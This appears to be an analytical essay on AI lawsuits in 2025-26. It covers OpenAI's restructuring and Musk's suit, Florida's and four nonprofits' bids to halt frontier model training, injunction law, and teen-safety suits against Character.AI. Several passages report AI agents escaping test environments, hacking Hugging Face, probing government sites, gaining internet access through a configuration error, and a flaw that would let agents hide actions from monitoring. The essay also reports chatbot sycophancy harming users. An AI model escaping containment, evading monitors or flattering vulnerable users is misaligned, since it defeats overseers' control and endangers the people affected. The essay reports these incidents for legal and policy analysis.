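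Practising lawyers were cautious in 2026 about suing to prevent an AI disaster, a view that a Law360 headline summed up as "Not So Fast". Even the rules for harms that have already happened are unsettled. Barnes & Thornburg's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes competing views on how liability standards should apply to AI, or whether they should apply at all. Its first example is a suit over deepfake images.

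*The AI x-risk lawsuit waiting to happen*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a supporter of litigation who is not a lawyer, proposes another route, a case for reckless endangerment. It compares the public to an unwilling passenger in a car chase, whose driver could be prosecuted even if nobody got hurt. The author thinks the bar for such a case in the United States is high. Endangerment is also normally a crime, so a prosecutor, not a nonprofit, would have to bring the charge.

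Ball best answers the complaint about targets by arguing that experts choose badly too. The EU's AI Act, Colorado's AI law and two prominent California bills did not mention sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with its user, although it is a main issue in the Raine case. Safety researchers had better methods for measuring bioweapon risks than for deciding how a chatbot should treat a troubled teenager. A court noticed the problem because a family sued over it. But Ball is defending lawsuits over harms that have occurred, and he still thinks they could "squash the American AI industry" if left unchecked.

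The November plaintiffs, Irreplaceable Education Fund and its partners, try to connect the two kinds of risk. Their complaint opens with the escape of hundreds of OpenAI agents from their test environments in July 2026, which they allege the company did not discover for days. They treat such incidents as evidence of a larger danger. Even if a judge accepts that evidence, it may more easily support an order to improve the containment of agents than an order to stop building models.

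### Developers outside the order

The November complaint does not name Microsoft, Amazon or any Chinese developer. An injunction would leave them free to continue, and customers, engineers and investors could move to them. Opponents of any slowdown add that this would give China the lead. Critics who want strict rules worry that the work might move to less careful companies. A legislature could regulate every company that sells in its market, including future ones.

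Some users could also switch to a model they run on their own computers. Ball asks what would happen if a case like Raine's involved such a model, whose developer could not monitor the conversation. A court could order OpenAI to end conversations about self-harm, but it could not recall copies of an open model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

A defendant couldn't simply hand its project to a friendly firm, because American courts can punish people who knowingly help someone evade an injunction. The plaintiffs also object, in a complaint quoted by the Associated Press, that no other industry may treat its development of unsafe products as "inevitable". That is a sound answer to a company that uses its rivals as an excuse, since a factory may not pollute a river just because another factory would. But it does not show whether stopping one company would reduce the overall harm.

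How much work would move to other developers depends on how far behind they are and how much they rely on the leaders. A one-year freeze on the five defendants would achieve little if a sixth company were three months behind them, but more if that company were three years behind or had been making progress mainly by copying what the five released.

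## The case for lawsuits as bargaining pressure

Most American civil cases end without a trial, and many disputes end before anyone sues. Some scholars therefore judge litigation less by what courts order than by what the parties concede. On this view, AI lawsuits seldom stop the technology but can change the terms on which companies deploy it. A developer might accept outside safety tests to settle a case, even if no judge would have ordered it to stop deployment.

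### How a lawsuit can work without an order

*Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (1979), by Robert Mnookin and Lewis Kornhauser, explains how the law affects divorcing couples who never go to trial. Most couples divide their property and arrange custody themselves, but each spouse has some idea of what a judge would do if the talks failed. A parent who would probably win custody can ask for more in return for giving some of it up. Uncertainty matters too, since a parent who dreads losing the children may give up a lot to avoid a small chance of it.

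Suppose a court-ordered halt would cost an AI company $2 billion, the chance of one is 5%, and defending the case would cost $20 million. The company can expect to lose $120 million by fighting, so it should accept any safety measure that costs less and ends the case. If the chance of a halt is zero, the company should offer no more than the $20 million it would spend on lawyers. Even plaintiffs who only want a settlement therefore need a believable threat of a halt, unless they can threaten something else, such as embarrassing disclosures.

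A lawsuit can also affect people who aren't part of it. Marc Galanter, a law professor, argued in *The Radiating Effects of Courts* (1983) that courts settle only a small share of disputes directly and influence many more through the signals they send. A ruling against one chatbot company helps its rivals, their insurers and other injured users estimate what a similar claim is worth. If a judge quickly dismissed the November 2026 suit against five AI developers, however, other developers would learn that they had little to fear from similar suits.

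*Rights at Work* (1994), by the political scientist Michael McCann, covers more than a dozen American campaigns for pay equity, the principle that jobs done mostly by women should pay as much as comparable jobs done mostly by men. McCann interviewed over 140 activists and found that, although the courts largely rejected their legal theory, litigation had helped them recruit members, describe low pay as an injustice and put pressure on employers. In Washington State, a union won at trial in 1983 and lost on appeal in 1985, yet a few months later the state agreed to a settlement that raised pay. The lawsuit may have sped up the raises more than it caused them, because the legislature had voted in 1983 to phase in pay equity over ten years.

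Gerald Rosenberg, who doubts that courts can bring about major reform, criticised the book in 1996 on the grounds that activists' recollections could not show whether lawsuits had changed people's minds, or union organising and the women's movement had. McCann replied that Rosenberg was wrong to treat a court ruling as a separate force with a measurable impact, because ideas about legal rights had shaped what the activists wanted in the first place. McCann's interviews are good evidence of how campaigners came to see their cause but weaker evidence of why an employer gave in. For AI safety, the company's behaviour matters most.

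In *Winning Through Losing* (2011), the law professor Douglas NeJaime argued that even a defeat can help a movement. Its leaders can use the loss to raise money and rally supporters, or to persuade legislators that the courts will not help. Lilly Ledbetter lost a pay discrimination case in the U.S. Supreme Court in 2007 because she had complained too late, and in 2009 Congress changed the deadline. But a defeat can also leave a precedent that hurts later plaintiffs. If the November suit failed, the nonprofits could tell Congress that existing law is inadequate, but Public Citizen has been saying that it is enough.

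### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human work, benefits all of humanity. From 2019 it ran its business through a for-profit company that the nonprofit controlled. In December 2024 it proposed to end that control. A public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would fund charitable work in areas such as health care and education. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests.

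Public Citizen asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to review OpenAI's nonprofit status in early 2024, and wrote again after Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued the company that February. Public Citizen's *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission* describes how the second letter drew on Musk's complaint, including his allegation that OpenAI had stopped publishing details of its models for commercial reasons. If the nonprofit no longer served its purpose, the group wanted it dissolved and its assets given to another charity.

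In April 2025 a coalition called Not For Private Gain wrote to Bonta and to Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated. The coalition's leaders include a former OpenAI employee and two lawyers from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The coalition warned that the plan threatened OpenAI's founding purpose and would remove the safeguards protecting it (ProMarket, 2025).

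Musk, who had given OpenAI about $40 million, sued separately, alleging that its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, had broken a promise to run it as a charity. He dropped his first case, in a California state court, and sued again in federal court in August 2024. Musk also owned a competitor, xAI, which joined him as a plaintiff, so this was not advocacy litigation in the usual sense.

On March 4, 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers denied Musk's request for a preliminary injunction against OpenAI's conversion. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), she called his chance of winning a "toss-up", which was not enough for an injunction. Musk had emails in which Altman supported the nonprofit structure, but no contract that attached conditions to his gifts. The defendants had evidence that Musk had once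 considered turning OpenAI into a business himself.

But she took the underlying claim seriously. She wrote that if Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, the rest of the injunction test would favour him, partly because the public suffers irreparable harm when tax-subsidised money pays for a charity's conversion into a business. She offered to try that claim in autumn 2025, since the full case would probably not be ready until 2027 or 2028. In April 2025 she set the trial for March 2026 instead, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk-Altman Fight Over OpenAI Overhaul Set for March Trial* (2025).

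On May 5, 2025, two months after Musk lost his motion, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The attorneys general spent months negotiating the details and agreed in October not to object to the revised plan. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the nonprofit appoints the new corporation's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI must also give Bonta 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, and make senior managers available to his office every quarter.

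Delaware obtained similar terms, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The Not For Private Gain coalition counted 20 concessions in all. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) calls the outcome a substantial improvement on the December 2024 proposal but a significant downgrade from the nonprofit's earlier control of the whole business. The committee could already halt releases, so the agreements preserved that safeguard rather than creating it. How much the attorneys general gained therefore depends on whether the result is compared with OpenAI's old structure or its opening offer. A company that expects resistance could make an extreme proposal and then give up things it never needed.

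Critics doubted that the remaining safeguards would work. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman, Public Citizen's president, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. All but one of the directors sat on both boards. Not For Private Gain also noted that the nonprofit would receive extra shares if the company's share price rose at least tenfold within 15 years, which could tempt it to favour speed over caution.

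Musk continued his lawsuit, and his lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said the attorneys general could not "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). At the trial in spring 2026, Musk asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman, dismantle the for-profit company and transfer up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit (Ruwitch, 2026). On May 18 the jury took about two hours to find that he had sued too late. Its verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jurors answered only the questions about the deadline and did not rule on the allegations themselves (The Decoder, 2026). Musk said he would appeal.

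### Who moved OpenAI

Musk's lawsuit had produced no injunction, payment or settlement by the end of the trial. All the binding conditions came from two officials who had not sued. The California agreement also did not affect other litigation, so OpenAI's concessions did not resolve Musk's lawsuit.

Mnookin and Kornhauser's theory still fits the deal well, because the attorneys general could have gone to court. In Delaware the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity, so Jennings didn't face the standing problem that stops many advocacy groups. Musk lost his self-dealing claim partly because he had no current role at OpenAI and Bonta had not authorised him to bring it. Jennings reminded the company that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". OpenAI also had a reason to settle quickly, since half of SoftBank's $40 billion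 investment depended on the restructuring.

Musk's suit may have helped in less visible ways. It gave Public Citizen material for its second letter, though the group had started its campaign before he sued. It also exposed OpenAI to a trial at which a judge might have undone the restructuring. In a May letter to Bonta, OpenAI (2025) acknowledged that some of the arguments in a petition against its plans were also at issue in Musk's case. An official considering those arguments could hardly ignore a federal judge's view that the central one was a toss-up.

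### Telling a cause from a coincidence

Supporters of litigation can credit a lawsuit with almost any later change. AI companies update their products constantly, so some safety improvement will follow nearly every complaint. Several chatbot companies added protections for teenagers after families sued, but the companies were also facing regulators and bad publicity. If supporters treat a victory as evidence that litigation works, a settlement as evidence of its leverage and a defeat as inspiration for a movement, then no result could count against the theory that lawsuits create bargaining pressure. Anyone who claims that a suit had indirect effects should be able to say what would have happened without it.

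Timing can at least rule out some claims. OpenAI proposed to remove the nonprofit's control ten months after Musk first sued, so his suit did not deter the proposal. OpenAI dropped the proposal in May 2025, seven months after Jennings opened her review, two months after the judge offered a fast trial and only weeks after the coalition's letter. Any of these could have contributed. If a company had planned a change before a complaint arrived, that would be much stronger evidence against the plaintiffs' influence.

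In its May announcement, OpenAI (2025) credited "civic leaders" and discussions with the two attorneys general, and did not mention Musk. A defendant has little reason to credit the person suing it, so the omission proves little. The Delaware Department of Justice also credits the two attorneys general with prompting the reversal, but officials tend to claim credit. Its account is more useful on how the review began, which it attributes to news of the planned conversion rather than to Musk's case.

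Internal documents are better evidence because people usually write them before they know the outcome. Musk's case made public Brockman's work journals and text messages between Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, according to SFist (2026). But the journal entries that drew the most attention date from 2017, so they cannot explain the board's 2025 decision. Minutes or emails from the spring of 2025 that discussed the risk of losing to Musk would be far more helpful. Alternatively, Musk may have influenced the decision as a bidder rather than as a plaintiff. He offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI's assets in February 2025. Not For Private Gain cites a Financial Times report from that month that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit new powers to fend off a hostile takeover.

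Another check is whether similar companies made the same change without being sued. OpenAI described the public benefit corporation as the standard form for its rivals, including Anthropic, so industry practice can explain why OpenAI wanted that form but not why it kept a nonprofit in charge. This suggests outside pressure, but it doesn't show whether the pressure came from Musk or the attorneys general, because OpenAI was the only one of these companies dealing with either. Anthropic had never been a charity that officials could hold to its purpose.

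As Galanter's argument implies, a lawsuit against one company may frighten its rivals into making the same change, and a researcher who compares them will then wrongly conclude that the suit had no effect. The rivals' internal documents and the timing of their changes can reveal this influence, for example if they changed course just after a ruling against the defendant and their lawyers had cited it. On the available evidence, the attorneys general probably did the most to keep OpenAI's nonprofit in control, while Musk's suit may have given them more leverage.

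## Whether a court could order AI developers to stop

The threat of a halt gives plaintiffs bargaining power only if a judge might order one. Plaintiffs asked two state courts for such orders in the autumn of 2026. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed a motion against OpenAI on September 28, and the four nonprofits sued in San Francisco on November 12. By early December there was no public sign that either court had ordered a developer to stop.

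### The nonprofits' suit

The plaintiffs are Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, which ABC News describes as online safety and consumer advocacy groups. They sued the five companies and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI.

Irreplaceable Education Fund and its partners allege in their complaint that AI agents have carried out hacks and caused other harm, and that the developers do not understand their systems well enough to control them. The nonprofits expect worse harm because today's models are "the least capable they will ever be". They quote the defendants' own statements, including a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity" and Mark Zuckerberg's remarks about keeping control of superintelligence.

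The allegation about control matters most for the remedy, because a halt is much easier to justify if no known security measure could contain the agents.

California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) treats a business practice as unlawful if it breaks almost any other law, so the plaintiffs need to identify another law that the companies broke. According to ABC News, they allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with the use of property such as computer systems. Those phrases closely follow California's definition of a nuisance, which covers anything that injures health or obstructs the free use of property.

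Suing directly for public nuisance would be harder. A private plaintiff in California has to show that the nuisance specially injured it, which would be difficult when the danger is to all of humanity. The UCL has no such requirement. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), the California Supreme Court let a private company use the UCL against supermarkets that allegedly sold cigarettes to children, even though the criminal law on such sales gave the company no right to sue. Voters later tightened the rules on who may bring a UCL case, but plaintiffs can still base UCL claims on violations of such laws.

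The nonprofits would then have to prove that the interference is substantial and unreasonable. Their best precedent may be *People v. ConAgra* (2017), in which a California appeals court held three companies liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. AI developers also sell something they describe as dangerous. But the paint companies had to pay to remove a hazard from old houses, decades after they had stopped selling the paint. The court did not have to decide whether a manufacturer should stop developing new products.

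Interference with computers also has to be more than an annoyance. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former employee had sent thousands of Intel workers emails criticising the company. The California Supreme Court rejected an injunction against him because the emails had not damaged or impaired Intel's computers. That case concerned trespass, and an agent that breaks into a server does far more than send unwelcome email. The developers can still point out that the server's owner suffered the interference, while the nonprofits suffered a different harm.

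### Lost money or property

Until 2004 anyone could bring a UCL case on behalf of the general public. Some lawyers used this to extract settlements from small businesses over trivial violations, and California's voters responded with Proposition 64. A private plaintiff must now have suffered an "injury in fact" and "lost money or property" as a result of the practice, so someone who is only worried about a product cannot sue under the UCL.

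In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court decided that an advocacy group can meet this test by spending staff time. Aetna, a health insurer, had a policy of penalising doctors who referred patients outside its network. The association, which represents doctors, estimated that its staff had spent 200 to 250 hours investigating the policy and advising members about it. The court reasoned that the association had paid for those hours and could have used them for something else.

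The court limited this to groups that had a genuine mission before the dispute and spent the resources countering a threat to that mission. A group cannot count the costs of the lawsuit or of preparing for it.

The nonprofits must show that the resources they say they diverted meet these conditions. Public Citizen should find this fairly easy because of its long record of consumer work. A newer group that exists to campaign about AI will find it harder because the developers can argue that responding to AI incidents is its normal work, so it diverted nothing. The plaintiffs must also connect a loss to each defendant. Time spent responding to the hacks by OpenAI's agents would not obviously give them a claim against Meta.

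The developers may also challenge *Aetna* itself. Proposition 64's stated purpose was to stop suits by people without an injury under the federal Constitution. A year after *Aetna*, the U.S. Supreme Court held in the mifepristone case that a group cannot create such an injury by spending money. California's high court could follow that decision, but a trial judge in San Francisco has to apply *Aetna* until it does.

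Moving the case to federal court would be of limited help to the developers. A company sued in its home state generally cannot remove a case just because the plaintiffs come from elsewhere, so the developers would need to show that the claim depends on federal law. If they succeeded and then argued that the nonprofits lacked federal standing, the federal court would usually return the case to state court rather than dismiss it.

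### Florida's motion

Uthmeier sues for the state, so he does not have to rely on staff time. He filed the case on June 1, 2026, after opening an investigation that he expanded to consider possible criminal charges (Rohrer, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*, 2026). The suit alleges that OpenAI aggressively marketed an unsafe product and that ChatGPT helped people commit violent crimes, including a 2025 shooting at Florida State University (Wheatley, *Florida AG asks court to prevent OpenAI from advancing its frontier models*, 2026). OpenAI is fighting the suit and maintains that its safety protocols are sufficient.

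The case spent part of the summer in federal court, but by mid-September a judge in Fort Pierce had sent it back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Two weeks later Uthmeier filed his motion with the circuit court in Highlands County, Florida.

The return to state court probably helps Florida. The state's judges normally require a plaintiff to show a substantial likelihood of success, irreparable harm, that damages would be inadequate, and that an injunction would benefit the public. But when a government enforces a law that protects the public, Florida appeals courts have presumed irreparable harm, as in *Ware v. Polk County* (2005). Uthmeier could therefore meet the requirement that causes private plaintiffs the most trouble, but he would still have to show that OpenAI probably broke the law.

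The motion asks the court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent, and misrepresenting how safe, reliable and accurate ChatGPT is. OpenAI would also have to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT. Florida also objects to the chatbot's use of first-person language and to features that prolong conversations, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). The order would apply to Sam Altman as well as the company, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*.

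A judge could grant some of these requests and refuse others. Courts regularly order companies to stop making false claims about a product, which consumer law clearly covers. The limit on new models is much further from an ordinary consumer case. If OpenAI misled its customers about safety, the obvious remedy is to make it stop. Florida would have to explain why the company must also change how it does research.

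Florida's answer relies heavily on OpenAI's own words. In its motion, the state calls this "a rare request for an injunction where the Defendants themselves have publicly endorsed it" and says they "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". Uthmeier invited Altman to join the request if he had meant what he said about slowing down. Altman's remarks are useful evidence that slower development could serve the public, but they do not amount to consent, because a chief executive can want every developer to slow down together and still oppose an order that binds only his company.

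### OpenAI's training pause

OpenAI announced on Friday, September 25, that it had paused training its most capable models. Florida's motion came the following Monday, September 28, so it did not cause the pause. OpenAI cited the pause when it responded to the motion that day through its spokesperson Drew Pusateri, who said, "On Friday, we announced we've paused training our most capable models" (as quoted by Wheatley).

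OpenAI announced the training pause hours after disclosing that it was reviewing incidents in which its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites, as Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. OpenAI said that it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards. In October it gave a more specific reason for the pause, saying that one of its research models had exploited a configuration error in September to gain limited internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

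OpenAI used the pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. It fixed the flaws they found, barred internet access and resumed training on October 1, six days after announcing the pause. Florida had been suing the company since June, which may have added to the pressure from lawmakers and outside experts. But OpenAI did not cite the lawsuit as a reason for the pause, and the security incident is enough to explain it.

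OpenAI had already halted some aspects of training for two weeks after the July escape, in which its models hacked the AI company Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). The company expects to have to "hit pause" again.

Both sides can use these pauses in court. Plaintiffs can argue that OpenAI survived two of them, so a short halt is possible and wouldn't ruin the company. OpenAI can argue that it already stops when it finds a problem, so a court order is unnecessary. American courts are usually sceptical of that argument, because a defendant that stops voluntarily can start again at any time.

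A review published on October 22 gives Florida a better argument than the pauses do. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, Reuters reports. This suggests that outsiders can find problems a developer has missed, which is the main reason to require independent guardrails. It supports stopping development altogether less strongly, because the reviewers found specific flaws that a company can repair.

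### No duty to stop

Developers' most basic defence will be that no existing law forbids training a model. In California, they could add that the legislature has already decided how to regulate the most capable models. SB 53, a 2025 state law, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents but does not stop them from building new systems.

Under the California Supreme Court's decision in *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), plaintiffs cannot use the UCL against conduct that the legislature has clearly permitted, but merely failing to ban conduct does not count as permitting it. SB 53 looks more like a failure to ban, because it imposes some duties on developers without granting them a right to train whatever they want.

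The developers might do better to ask the judge to abstain. In *Desert Healthcare District v. PacifiCare* (2001), a California appeals court refused to use the UCL to police how health plans paid doctors' groups, because that would have drawn it into complex economic policy better left to legislators and regulators. A freeze on AI development raises the same concern on a larger scale. The nonprofits can reply that no regulator currently has the power to license these models, so a court that abstained would not be deferring to anybody. That is a fair point about agencies, but a judge might still prefer to defer to the legislature.

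### The constitutional objections

AI companies often argue that the First Amendment protects what their models produce. This argument is stronger against an injunction, because American courts are particularly hostile to orders that forbid speech in advance. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down an order shutting a scandal-mongering newspaper that a state court had declared a public nuisance, so calling something a nuisance does not remove its constitutional protection.

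The free speech argument is stronger against some of the requested orders than others. False advertising has no First Amendment protection, so Florida can ask a judge to stop OpenAI from making misleading claims about safety. Asking to keep all minors off ChatGPT is riskier for the state because the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a California ban on selling violent video games to children in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). A rule against a chatbot saying "I" directly regulates words. Training a model looks more like conduct, and the plaintiffs would argue that they object to what agents do to other people's computers, regardless of what the agents write. On free speech alone, the request to limit training may be easier to defend than some of Florida's smaller requests.

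Federal law overrides conflicting state law, but Congress has not passed a general AI statute that these suits could conflict with. The federal children's privacy law overrides inconsistent state rules, but in *Jones v. Google* (2023) a federal appeals court allowed state claims that matched the federal requirements. Florida's request about children under 13 appears to match them. A state judge has no duty to follow President Trump's wish for rapid development, because it is not a law.

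Trump's dealings with other countries could matter more. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a California law on Holocaust-era insurance because it interfered with presidential agreements with European governments. Condon reports that in September 2026 Trump agreed with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers and coordinate on safety, then said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Developers could argue that a state-ordered freeze would undermine his negotiating position. But coordinating on safety does not obviously require American companies to keep training, and the argument would be more persuasive coming from the president's lawyers than from the companies' own.

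Another objection is that one state would be governing work that affects the whole country. This is a bigger problem for Florida than for California, where Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all have their headquarters. Florida would be trying to control research that OpenAI carries out in other states, for customers who mostly live outside Florida. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote in *BMW v. Gore* (1996) that a state may not punish a company to change its lawful conduct in other states.

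States have considerable power over what companies sell within their borders. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers in other states raised nearly all of the pigs. A Florida judge could similarly forbid OpenAI from offering new models in Florida unless an independent body had checked them. OpenAI might then have new models checked before releasing them anywhere, or it might withhold them from Florida.

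### An order that a company could follow

A judge can punish a company for contempt only if the order made clear what the company had to do. Florida's rules require an injunction to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail. An order requiring "independent safety guardrails" doesn't meet that standard unless it names the reviewers, the tests and the passing score. The nonprofits' request similarly needs a definition of a "new" model.

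Lawyers could draft a clearer order by borrowing from SB 53, which defines a frontier model partly by the computation used to train it, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. The order could forbid training runs above that figure. It would be fairly easy to enforce, since a developer knows how much computing power it uses. But it would miss models that become dangerous with less computation, through better algorithms or data. A lower threshold would cover more of these models but also restrict more harmless research.

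An order requiring developers to keep agents off the internet during training would be even clearer. OpenAI adopted this kind of restriction in October, so it could hardly argue that the order was impossible to understand or follow. The order would also be more closely tied to the incidents in the complaint than a freeze would, but it wouldn't address models that become dangerous after release.

### A small chance of an enormous harm

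Most people who want AI development to stop do not claim that the next model will probably cause a catastrophe. They argue that even a small chance is too much when the harm would be so large. Judge Richard Posner, an economist by inclination, wrote a rule for preliminary injunctions that can accommodate this view. *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986) was a dispute between a distributor of surgical staplers and their manufacturer. Posner held that a court should grant the injunction if

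P × (harm to the plaintiff without it) > (1 − P) × (harm to the defendant with it).

P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial. The left side is the expected harm from wrongly refusing the order, and the right side is the expected harm from wrongly granting it.

Suppose the nonprofits have a 20% chance of winning (P = 0.2), a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, and waiting for a trial would cost the developers $5 billion. If going ahead without an injunction creates a 1% risk of the catastrophe, the expected harm is $10 billion. Multiplying that by 0.2 gives $2 billion for the plaintiffs, which is less than the developers' $4 billion (0.8 × $5 billion), so the judge should refuse the injunction. If the risk is 5%, the expected harm is $50 billion and the plaintiffs' figure rises to $10 billion, so the judge should grant it. The two sides are equal at a risk of 2%.

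These figures are invented, and the result is very sensitive to them. If a halt would cost the developers $50 billion, the right side rises to $40 billion and even the 5% risk is too small. Also, only the risk that the injunction would remove before trial counts. If other companies kept working and the order cut the danger from 5% to 4.5%, it would avert an expected $5 billion in harm, or $1 billion after multiplying by 0.2. The plaintiffs would then lose even with the cheaper halt.

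A court would also have to decide whose harm counts. The nonprofits' own loss is some staff time, while the catastrophe would harm everyone. The court can consider everyone else as part of the public interest, but then nearly the whole case would rest on harm to people who are not parties to it. Florida has an advantage here because its attorney general represents the state's roughly 23 million residents, who are among those at risk.

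A federal court would probably not reach this calculation. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Winter* decision requires irreparable harm to be likely, so a judge should not grant the order on a 5% risk, however large the potential harm. The plaintiffs could rely instead on a harm that is likely, such as further break-ins by AI agents, but it would be too small to justify a freeze. A 90% chance of $100 million in damage has an expected cost of $90 million, or $18 million after multiplying by 0.2, compared with $4 billion on the developers' side. Some federal courts, including those in California, still accept a weaker legal case when the hardships strongly favour the plaintiff, but they also require harm to be likely.

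California's state courts are more flexible. Their judges weigh both the plaintiff's chance of winning and the harm each side would suffer before trial, and a strong showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on the other. The state's high court applied this test in *Butt v. State of California* (1992) when it largely upheld an order that kept schools in Richmond open after their district ran out of money six weeks before the end of the school year. This test is closer to Posner's approach because a judge can consider both the size and the probability of a harm when comparing the two sides.

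This flexibility has limits, because a plaintiff's fears about the future cannot replace evidence, as a California appeals court held in 2000 in a dispute over control of a church. The children in Richmond were certain to lose six weeks of school. The nonprofits can easily prove that the developers intend to train new models, but they would also need a credible estimate of how much danger that adds. The companies' general warnings don't provide one, and experts disagree widely about how large the added danger is.

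The nonprofits might be unable to afford a preliminary injunction even if they persuaded the judge. A California court that grants one must require the plaintiff to post a bond, which compensates the defendant if the order turns out to be wrong. A bond covering 1% of the developers' $5 billion loss would be $50 million. A Florida judge can excuse the state from posting a bond. The nonprofits would not need one for a permanent injunction after winning at trial, but the developers could train several more generations of models before then.

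## What lawsuits have changed in chatbots and image generators

Lawsuits over AI products already on sale have got further than attempts to stop new models. Families have sued Character.AI and OpenAI over suicides and other harm, and both companies have since restricted what teenagers can do with their chatbots. In March 2026 a Dutch judge ordered xAI to stop its chatbot, Grok, from undressing people in photographs. How much credit the lawsuits deserve for these changes depends heavily on the order of events.

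### Character.AI and its teenage users

Character.AI's users talk to chatbots that play fictional characters or imitate real people. Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, was 14 when he died by suicide in 2024 after months of such conversations. That October, she sued the company, its two founders and Google in a federal court in Florida. She asked for damages and a court order requiring warnings and better filters.

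In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of Garcia's case against Character.AI. The company had argued that product liability law did not apply because a chatbot is a service. Conway treated it as a product because Garcia's allegations concerned specific design features, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). A claim that the app failed to check users' ages could therefore go ahead, but it would be much harder to use product law for a claim about the ideas in a conversation.

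The company also argued that the First Amendment protects its users' right to receive what the chatbot writes. Conway let the company assert its users' rights but was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output is protected speech, which left the question open. In July she denied the company's request for an early appeal. Her ruling does not bind other judges, but later plaintiffs learned from it how to write their complaints.

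On the day Garcia sued, Character.AI announced changes to stop minors from having sexual conversations with its chatbots, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. Such changes take more than a few hours to design and test, so the company must have started work before the complaint arrived, although it may have known that a lawsuit or a news story was coming.

Character.AI made a much bigger change a year later, announcing on October 29, 2025, that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by November 25 and be limited to two hours a day until then, as Nolan (2025) reports in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*. Teenagers could still make videos and stories with the characters. The ban affected about 10% of the company's 20 million users, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety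 Commissioner, lists the ban as in force from November 25.

In its statement, the company cited news reports and questions from regulators as its reasons and did not mention the lawsuits. Both reasons are plausible. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating how seven companies' chatbots affected children, and reporters had just found a Character.AI chatbot modelled on Jeffrey Epstein that kept flirting with someone who had said she was a child. California had enacted a law on companion chatbots two weeks before the announcement, and the day before it, two US senators proposed banning AI companions for minors.

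The lawsuits better explain why Character.AI went as far as a ban. Meta was part of the same FTC inquiry, and Reuters had obtained internal documents suggesting that its guidelines allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta disputed the examples and removed them, and it responded with controls that let parents block its AI characters rather than with a ban. Character.AI is a much smaller company, one large verdict could have ruined it, and a judge had already let a case over a child's death proceed. The company also conceded in its statement that open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly", which is close to the plaintiffs' argument that the design itself was at fault. The suits were probably an important cause of the ban, though regulators and politicians may have determined its timing.

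Meetali Jain of the Tech Justice Law Project, who represented several of the families, called the ban a "good first step". She objected that the company had kept the design features that make people, including adults, emotionally dependent on a chatbot.

Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle in January 2026 (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the deal or ask to reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The defendants also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, but the terms were not immediately available (ABC 17 News). Two families in Texas had asked for a stronger remedy than Garcia had, an order taking the whole app offline until the company made it safe, but the app stayed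 online.

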